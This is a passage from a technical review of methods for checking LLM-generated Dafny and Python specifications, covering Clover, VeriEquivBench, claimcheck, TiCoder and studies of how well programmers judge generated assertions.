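The results on weakened specifications show how much Clover relies on Dafny's comparison. With ten attempts, the four reconstruction tests other than docstring-to-specification produced 33 rejections between them. They can therefore have caught at most 33 of the 60 weakened specifications, so the docstring-to-specification test must have caught at least 27 on its own. The specification-to-code test is meant to detect weak specifications, but it missed 44 of them with ten attempts. A weak specification permits many programs, and GPT-4 tends to write the obvious one, which is usually the original. Sun and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could sometimes produce the right code from an incomplete description.

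### A lenient judge of docstrings

Both tests that end in a docstring use GPT-4 to compare whether two texts describe the same behavior. Its instructions require all details to be exactly the same, but according to Sun and colleagues, it detected contradictions and often missed details that appeared in only one text. A weakened specification produces this kind of difference because the docstring written from it leaves out part of the original without contradicting it. With ten attempts, the specification-to-docstring test passed 47 of the 60 weakened specifications.

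The procedure makes this leniency worse. GPT-4 writes three docstrings per attempt and only one has to match, so ten attempts give a bad specification 30 chances to pass. The specification-to-docstring test's perfect score on correct programs is therefore little evidence that it can tell good specifications from bad ones.

### What zero in 240 can show

If the 240 errors were independent samples, a checker with a true acceptance rate of 1.2% would accept none of them about one time in twenty. But the errors come from only 60 programs, and the four versions of each program are similar. If the checker always accepted or rejected all four together, the effective sample would be 60, and a true acceptance rate of 5% would be compatible with the result. The same 5% applies to each kind of error separately.

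These limits also apply only to errors like the ones tested, in short programs whose equivalents in other languages probably appear many times in GPT-4's training data. People planted the errors, so there was no particular reason to expect GPT-4 to make the same ones.

In another experiment, closer to the intended use, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the docstrings and had it write both the specification and the code, 20 times for each of the 60 tasks. Of the 1,200 results, 548 were correct, and Clover accepted 490 of those (89%). It accepted none of the 652 faulty ones. For 39 of the 60 tasks, Clover accepted at least one correct program. GPT-4 could have misread a docstring the same way in both the specification and the code, but apparently did not. However, many of the 652 faulty results probably failed to compile or failed the proof, and the docstrings were written to be unambiguous,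 which removes the most likely source of shared misreadings.

### Six faulty programs in an existing dataset

Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated from Python and annotated by hand. They had to leave out 15 that used helper functions, which Clover could not handle, and two whose docstrings did not determine a unique result. Clover accepted 24 of the remaining 33 and rejected nine. Sun and colleagues examined those nine and judged six to be faulty and three correct.

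Four of the six have a precondition that contradicts the docstring. A function that checks whether an array is sorted, for example, should accept empty arrays according to its docstring, but its precondition excludes them. The other two have postconditions that require next to nothing. One belongs to a function that determines whether a list contains another list. Its postcondition has this form:

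```
true  if  (the main list contains the other list)
```

The condition presumably should have `result` in place of `true`. As written, it holds whatever the function returns. The last line of the printed code sets the result to false, so the function never finds anything, but Dafny still verifies it.

### What agreement cannot reveal

Checking the docstring, specification and code against one another cannot detect an error that all three share. If all three keep one copy of each number, every reconstruction will match, even though the user wanted [1,3,4] from [1,2,3,2,4]. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover cannot detect an edge case that all three miss, though they had not come across one in their experiments. They also did not test for shared errors, and left out programs with errors in all three places. Their reason was that such a program either makes no sense or is simply a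 correct version of some other program, but that other program is still wrong for a user who wanted the original.

Checking also misses side effects that neither the docstring nor the specification mentions. In Dafny, a function may change an array only if its specification includes a `modifies` clause for that array. One of the paper's examples adds 3 to element 4 of an array and sets element 7 to 516. GPT-4 first omitted the clause, and Dafny reported the error. But the clause allows the function to change any element, and GPT-4's postconditions cover only elements 4, 7 and 8.

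Suppose now that the docstring also mentions only those three elements, but the code also sets element 0 to zero. The proof succeeds, and the docstring and specification match. The two checks that regenerate code will detect the extra change only if a test prints element 0 and its value was not already zero. GPT-4 may mention the change when it describes the code, but it often overlooks additions when it compares docstrings. Models made similar omissions about the state of objects on PostcondBench. Clover also does not check speed or the choice of algorithm.

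Tests that run code can miss faults on untested inputs. For example, a faulty "maximum" function might return the larger of the first and last elements, which gives 2 for [1,9,2]. If its specification required only that the result be in the array and at least as large as those two elements, Dafny would prove that the code meets the specification. GPT-4 might write a correct maximum function from the docstring, but comparing the two functions would not reveal the fault if they agreed on all five test arrays. Only the docstring-to-specification test can be relied on to catch this fault, because Dafny cannot prove that a specification that permits 2 is equivalent to one that requires 9.

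### From reconstruction to proof

In the test that let most weak specifications through, GPT-4 tries to rebuild the code from the specification. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) replaces this test with a proof. Dafny first proves, as in Clover, that the code meets the specification. It then tries to prove that any value satisfying the specification equals the function's result.

Take a function that returns the larger of two numbers a and b, with the single postcondition that the result is at least a. For a = 3 and b = 5 the code returns 5, but 4 also satisfies the postcondition. Dafny cannot prove that 4 equals 5, so the specification fails. Because Dafny uses only a method's postcondition when it verifies a call, the second proof in effect asks whether the specification allows just one result. If D(x, y) means that the specification accepts output y for input x, the condition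 is:

if D(x, y) and D(x, z), then y = z

Together with the first proof, this means that the specification accepts exactly what the code returns.

Only 61% of the programs in Clover's own dataset passed both proofs, although their authors had checked them by hand and intended each specification to determine a unique result. Some of the failures may be due to Dafny's limits as a prover. Zeng and colleagues examined all 14 failures in the dataset of 50 translated programs. Two programs failed the ordinary proof or ran out of time, and the other 12 had postconditions that were too weak. Zeng and colleagues repaired eight of these 12 and confirmed the repairs by proof.

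Of the 12 programs with weak postconditions, eight were not on Clover's list of faulty programs. Four of these eight use helper functions, which put them outside Clover's scope. Since Sun and colleagues excluded only two programs for other reasons, they must have considered at least one of the remaining four correct. One of those four finds the last position of a value in a sorted array. Its original postcondition accepted −1, meaning "not found", for every input. Its original loop also stopped one element too early, so it could miss a value at the end of the array.

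A drawback of the stricter test is that it rejects any specification that deliberately leaves something open. One of the eight searches an array for the first odd number and returns a success flag and a position. Zeng and colleagues repaired its specification by adding that, if there is no odd number, the position must equal the array's length, because that is what the code returns. If the docstring's author did not care about the position in that case, the repaired specification is wrong, because it would reject a program that returned −1.

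### When code and specification agree on the wrong task

An exact match between code and specification does not show that either one fits the request. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the task is to count the ways of arranging players in a tournament bracket. The generated code returns 2^(n − 1) for n players, and the specification requires the same number, so both proofs succeed even though the function is wrong. The formula counts the ways the matches can turn out. With four players it gives 8, but there are 3 ways to pair them for the first round, or 24 if their positions in the bracket matter.

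Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step that resembles Clover's specification-to-docstring test. Grok 4 translates the specification back into a task description, and Claude 4 Sonnet compares it with the original request. They also instruct Grok to first think of the least code that would satisfy the specification and then describe what that code does, an instruction Clover's prompt lacks. This exposes omissions in the specification. For example, when a specification for checking a visitor's path through a museum required only a result between 0 and 3, Grok described a function that approves every path.

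The paper gives only weak evidence of how well the comparison works. The verdict on the museum specification is about mountain elevations, and the one on the tournament is about a ski resort, so both evidently belong to other problems. A third verdict fits its problem. The researchers had removed the rule that consecutive rooms must be connected, and Claude scored the translation 30 out of 100 and named the missing rule.

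The results on new problems are more relevant to shared errors. With four attempts per problem, Claude 4 Sonnet passed the whole procedure on 76% of Clover's dataset but on none of a set of newly composed, harder problems. GPT-5 had the highest rate of provable matches between code and specification on the new problems, at 2.65%. The matching programs were often simplified ones that did not do what the task asked. So when a model wrote code and specification together, the two could agree because both left out the hard part. Much stronger models released since then may solve more of these problems, but a proof that code and specification agree would still not show that they meet the task's requirements.

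### Translating a formal statement back into prose

Some later tools focus on translating formal statements into ordinary language. The repair method of Mirchev, Costea and Singh (2024) changes the program, specification and test until all three are consistent, then translates the result into unambiguous prose for the developer to inspect.

A small tool called claimcheck (2026) makes only this comparison. In *New open tool*, a newsletter from its developers, fernanda calls the problem the tool addresses the intent gap, in this case the difference between the guarantee that was proven and the one people wanted. The user supplies requirements in English, each paired with the Dafny statement that supposedly covers it. According to the documentation on Socket's *claimcheck* page, Anthropic's small model Haiku first translates the formal statements into English without seeing the requirements.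 The larger model Sonnet then compares each translation with its requirement and confirms or disputes the match.

The developers tested claimcheck on 36 pairs from five small applications. In 8 of the pairs, they deliberately used a bad formal statement, such as one that is always true or covers too few cases.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, translator does not see the requirement | 104 of 108 (96%) | 3 |
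| One model translates and compares in a single prompt | 31 of 36 (86%) | 1 |
| Claude Code sees everything at once | 25 of 36 (69%) | 1 |

The developers conclude that hiding the requirement keeps the translator from reading it into the formal statement. This makes sense and supports blind reconstruction in general. But the three methods also differ in their models, their prompts and the verdicts they can give, so the gap may have other causes. Approving every pair would have scored 28 of 36, or 78%, which is better than Claude Code did. The best method's four errors could mean different things. If all four were bad statements that it confirmed, it missed 4 of 24, or one in six.

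A related tool, described on Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page, does the same for functions in TypeScript. Its documentation gives the example of a function that "clamps" a number x into the range from lo to hi, returning x if it lies in the range and the nearer end otherwise. The postcondition requires only that the result lie between lo and hi, so a function that always returned lo would satisfy it. For x = 5 and a range from 0 to 10, that function would return 0 instead of 5. A faithful translation of the postcondition would not mention x. Whether the model or a human reader notices this omission depends on how carefully they compare the two sentences.

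## Can people tell when a derived specification is wrong?

A machine can compare a specification with code, tests or another specification, but all of these may differ from what the docstring's author wanted. Only the author knows that, so a person often has to confirm the specification. This is meant to take less effort than reviewing the code, since a postcondition may fit on one line where the function takes thirty, and it has no loops to follow. But the review helps only if people notice when the postcondition is wrong.

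### An experiment with 86 programmers

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can tell when a derived specification is wrong. They chose 26 HumanEval functions from the dataset of Endres and colleagues, each with one correct and one wrong postcondition written by a GPT model. They left out postconditions that were trivial, very long or wrong only in their syntax.

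The participants were 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each was asked to judge ten assertions, and saw the function's docstring and code with each one. They had to assume the code was correct and decide whether each assertion described its behavior correctly. They also rated how completely the assertion covered that behavior and how confident they were.

Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion and was no higher when they were right than when they were mistaken. Programming experience, Python skill and practice in writing assertions made no measurable difference.

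The participants did a little better than guessing, although a coin flip would also catch half of the wrong assertions. They approved about 62% of all the assertions they saw. Someone who approved 62% at random would be right about 62% of the correct assertions and 38% of the wrong ones. The participants were right about 74% and 49%, so they did about 11 percentage points better on each kind. They did better on correct assertions than on wrong ones because they tended to approve.

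Such a review has little practical value. Suppose that 63% of the assertions are correct, as with GPT-4's full requests on HumanEval+. Out of 100 assertions, reviewers with these success rates would approve about 47 of the 63 correct ones and 19 of the 37 wrong ones. The share of correct assertions would rise from 63% to 71%, but the reviewers would reject about 16 correct ones.

Careful reading takes time. Participants who recognized a wrong assertion spent 123 seconds on it on average, while those who approved one spent 97.

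### An assertion with two faults

Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with `has_close_elements`, a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model might write a postcondition like this one, in which `ret` is the function's result:

```python
assert (not ret) or any(i != j and abs(i - j) < threshold
                        for i in numbers for j in numbers)
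```

It means that if the function returns `True`, the list must contain two different numbers that are closer than the threshold. The part `i != j` should stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself. But `i` and `j` are values, not positions, so the assertion also skips two equal numbers at different places in the list. It also checks nothing when the function returns `False`. With a threshold of 0.5, the results are:

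| List | Right answer | If the function returns `True` | If it returns `False` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] | `False` | rejects | accepts |
| [1.0, 1.2] | `True` | accepts | accepts |
| [1.0, 1.0] | `True` | rejects | accepts |

In the last row, the assertion rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. It is therefore wrong as well as too weak, and a function that always returned `False` would pass on every list. A version that compares positions and checks both answers repairs the two faults:

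```python
assert ret == any(abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold
                  for i in range(len(numbers)) for j in range(i))
```

Only 17.6% of the participants who saw a wrong assertion for this function recognized that it was wrong. The results varied greatly between functions. The table gives the three functions with the largest difference between the two kinds of assertion and the two with the smallest. On average, about 14 people judged each assertion, so the individual percentages are rough.

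| Function | Recognized the wrong assertion | Recognized the correct assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10% | 92% |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 18% |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 77% |
| `any_int` | 75% | 82% |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 61% |

The function `common` returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its wrong assertion compares the result with a list built from the first input without removing repeats. For the inputs [1,1,2] and [1,4], it requires [1,1] and rejects the right answer, [1]. The assertion contains the condition `ret.count(value) == 1`, which looks like a check for repeats and may be why nine in ten participants approved it. The correct assertion for `common` also has a weakness, because it accepts an empty list for any inputs, as does the Dafny specification for the same task that experts had labeled "strong".

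Participants were more often right about assertions with type checks or arithmetic equalities, and less often right about assertions with an "if … then" structure. These findings are tentative because Kaufman and colleagues looked for such patterns only after seeing the main result, but they fit the earlier evidence. In the study by Endres and colleagues, arithmetic equalities caught far more mutants than type checks did. Arithmetic equalities may therefore be both the easiest conditions to review and the most useful.

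### Explanations in English

Models usually supply a comment with an assertion, and a reader might expect it to help. The experiment had five versions of each assertion, one without a comment and four with comments of different quality. For the correct assertion of `common`, the comments made these claims:

| Comment | What it claims about the result |
|---|---|
| exact | every element is in both lists; sorted; no repeats |
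| under-specified | every element is in both lists; sorted |
| over-specified | as in the exact comment, and every element occurs exactly once in each list |
| incorrect | contains all the elements that the lists share |

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly, and they slowed participants by 11 to 20 seconds per assertion. The researchers had predicted in advance, in a registered hypothesis, that good comments would improve accuracy.

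Participants were significantly less accurate with under-specified comments than with exact ones. They were right 54% of the time with under-specified comments and 63% of the time without any comment, though this difference may be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with an under-specified one. Readers who rely on a comment may not look for a condition it leaves out. The evidence for the drop in accuracy relative to exact comments is not strong (p = 0.037, without a correction for multiple comparisons), and the researchers report no such drop for the other two kinds of flawed comment.

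Participants did no better with exact comments than with the assertion alone, even though an exact comment faithfully translates a wrong assertion into English and participants could compare it directly with the docstring. This matters for tools such as claimcheck, which also translate formal statements into English.

### Judging how strong an assertion is

Kaufman and colleagues compared participants' completeness ratings for the correct assertions with the share of mutants each assertion caught. The correlation was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. They conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. The correlation is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is too weak to help someone much in deciding whether a particular assertion is strong enough.

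This also makes high ratings hard to interpret. *SpecSyn* (2026) presents a system for writing formal specifications and includes a survey of 17 students, who rated 70 pairs of code and specification. They rated SpecSyn's specifications about as highly as the reference ones. SpecSyn's may have been as good, but reviewers who overlook faults would have given similar ratings even if they were worse.

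### How reviewers reach a verdict

To learn how people arrive at their judgments, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions for the five functions in the table above. Each programmer saw three wrong assertions and two correct ones, all with exact comments. The researchers identified five strategies, which participants often combined:

- comparing each condition in the assertion with the docstring or the code;
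- following the assertion's logic from start to finish;
- trying an example that the assertion should accept;
- looking for an example on which the assertion fails;
- relying on intuition.

Comparing conditions one by one worked well when the assertion resembled the description. One participant soon saw that the assertion for `any_int` did not check that the inputs were whole numbers, which the function requires. The method is less suited to an error like `i != j`, where a condition is present and looks right.

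A counterexample would expose that error, but participants rarely used one to discover a fault. They looked for a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault.

Of the 50 verdicts, 39 (78%) were right. On the same mix of assertions, the participants in the main experiment would have scored about 56%. Explaining their reasoning may have made people more careful, though ten people are too few to be sure. People relied at least partly on intuition for 12 verdicts, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. But people may turn to intuition when an assertion is hard, so relying on it may not have caused the errors.

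### Asking about examples

If people rarely look for a revealing example, a tool can find one for them. TiCoder, a system described by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, does this before it shows the user any code. A model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each consisting of an input and an output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and gives the test a score:

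score = (size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group)

Each test splits the candidates into those that pass it and those that fail it. TiCoder queries the user about the test with the highest score, because either answer eliminates many candidates.

Suppose that three of five candidate programs for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each number and two remove repeated numbers entirely. A test that requires [1,2,3,2,4] to become [1,2,3,4] splits the candidates three to two and scores 0.67. A test on [5,6,7] scores 0 because all five return the list unchanged. TiCoder shows the user the first test, and a user who wanted [1,3,4] answers that it should fail, which eliminates the three programs that keep one copy. If all five candidates had implemented the same misreading, no test would have separated them.

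Users can also answer that the function is undefined for an input, which in effect states a precondition. A question answered this way eliminates nothing. For one function, the highest-ranked test used an empty list, which crashes the reference program.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method with 15 programmers and three small tasks. In each task, participants had to find the only correct program among five. Each participant did one task with each of three assistants. The first showed all five programs. The second asked whether each of two tests should pass or fail, then removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third showed only the test inputs and asked for the right outputs.

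| Assistant | Right answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all the programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether tests should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for the outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but it means going from about 6 right answers out of 15 to about 13. The improvement to 64% and the differences in time could be due to chance.

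One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have approved 3 if the model had proposed it. A wrong answer here makes TiCoder remove every correct program.

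To test the method on more problems, the researchers replaced the user with a reference program that always answers correctly. On HumanEval, asking one question raised GPT-4's success rate from 61% to 76%, and asking five raised it to 79%. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits.

### Examples and formal expressions on the same task

The 84% from TiCoder and the 49% from the assertion experiment measure different skills. Kaufman and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict on a specification, while TiCoder's users had to pick one program out of five. Guessing is right half the time on the first task and a fifth of the time on the second. The TiCoder users' assistant also removed one or two of the wrong programs, so they had fewer to examine.

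Prasad, Austen and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. They studied regular expressions, which specify the texts a program should accept, and access policies, which specify who may do what with a file or machine. One group read a description and chose among four formal versions. Two other groups classified concrete examples as valid or invalid, and a tool called PICK eliminated the versions that disagreed with their classifications. One of these two groups could also see the formal versions. Each group had 50 people.

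| Task | Chose a formal version | Classified examples, versions hidden | Classified examples, versions visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's | 22% | 72% | 60% |
| Times of day | 62% | 84% | 66% |
| Dates | 26% | 66% | 70% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 70% | 66% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 66% | 68% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 64% | 60% |

Both groups with examples did better on every task, though the difference was significant for both only on the first, third and fifth. In the first task, every second letter had to be a b. The most popular wrong answer, chosen by 19 of the 50 people who saw only formal versions, accepts only words of even length, so it rejects "aba", which follows the rule. This error is easier to notice in a question about whether "aba" is valid than in the expression `((a|b)b)+`.

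None of the formal versions for dates was correct, so the correct answer was to reject them all. Most people who chose directly picked one anyway. Thirteen people in that group used regular expressions regularly, and none of them got both the dates and the words of a's and b's right.

PICK can compute an example on which two regular expressions differ. No method can do this for every pair of Python programs or assertions, so TiCoder relies on the model generating a test that distinguishes the candidates. Approving a few examples also does not determine the correct behavior on other inputs. For example, a user could approve an assertion's results on several lists without ever seeing a list with two equal numbers.

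### A formal query that reads like English

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, try to make the whole specification readable. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers remotely. The user would confirm a formal query such as this one:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
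```

The word "remote" in the query specifies which machine the file is on, which can be ambiguous in ordinary English. When the researchers asked six models to copy a file from one path to another, meaning on the remote machine, all six wrote code that fetched the file from the controlling computer instead. The query can also leave out technical details. A user can write "install numpy" without knowing that the package is called `python3-numpy` on Debian, because Astrogator looks up the name in a database that experts maintain.

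Astrogator then works out which changes the query requires and which the program makes, and accepts the program if it makes all the required ones. A program may also make changes the query doesn't require or depend on something the query doesn't mention, such as an existing user account. Astrogator can list these extra changes and assumptions for the user to approve.

The six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and 334 of them were correct according to tests on real operating systems. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 faulty ones (92%). Of the programs it accepted, 80% were correct.

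Of the 70 faulty programs that Astrogator accepted, 49 came from the file-copying task. They copied the file from the wrong computer, which works only if that computer has a file with the same contents. Astrogator reports this assumption, but no user reviewed it during the evaluation. If users had rejected all 49, the share of accepted programs that were correct would have risen to 93%.

These figures measure the verifier, not the people who would use it. The researchers wrote all 21 queries by hand, and no user had to spot a faulty one. Unlike a comment, a query cannot leave out a condition that the verifier checks, because the query is itself the specification. But readers of exact comments also had an accurate description, and it did not improve their judgment. The approach is also limited to narrow fields. Councilman and colleagues expect that a query language for all of Python would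 either leave out too much or become as detailed as code.

### Reviewing a specification for one's own request

Participants in these experiments judged small tasks that other people had written. Someone who requests a function knows better what it should do, which would help with an ambiguous phrase like "remove duplicates". Kaufman and colleagues dropped three functions because of ambiguities, so their experiment provides little evidence about this kind of error. Knowing the intent would help less with `has_close_elements`, where the difficulty is noticing that `i != j` compares values. Participants could also assume that the program they were given was correct, which a person with newly generated code could not do.

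The assertions came from models several years old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they do make may be harder to notice. In the audit of CLEVER, most of Claude's errors were missing or misstated requirements, which a reader can find only by comparing the specification closely with the request. Reviewers who see mostly correct specifications may also become quicker to approve them.

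Explicit specifications can still make people more cautious about the code itself. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which explicit specifications reduced developers' overconfidence in generated code by about 45 percentage points during initial development, because they made missing requirements easier to see. This helps only if the specification contains the requirement that the code missed.
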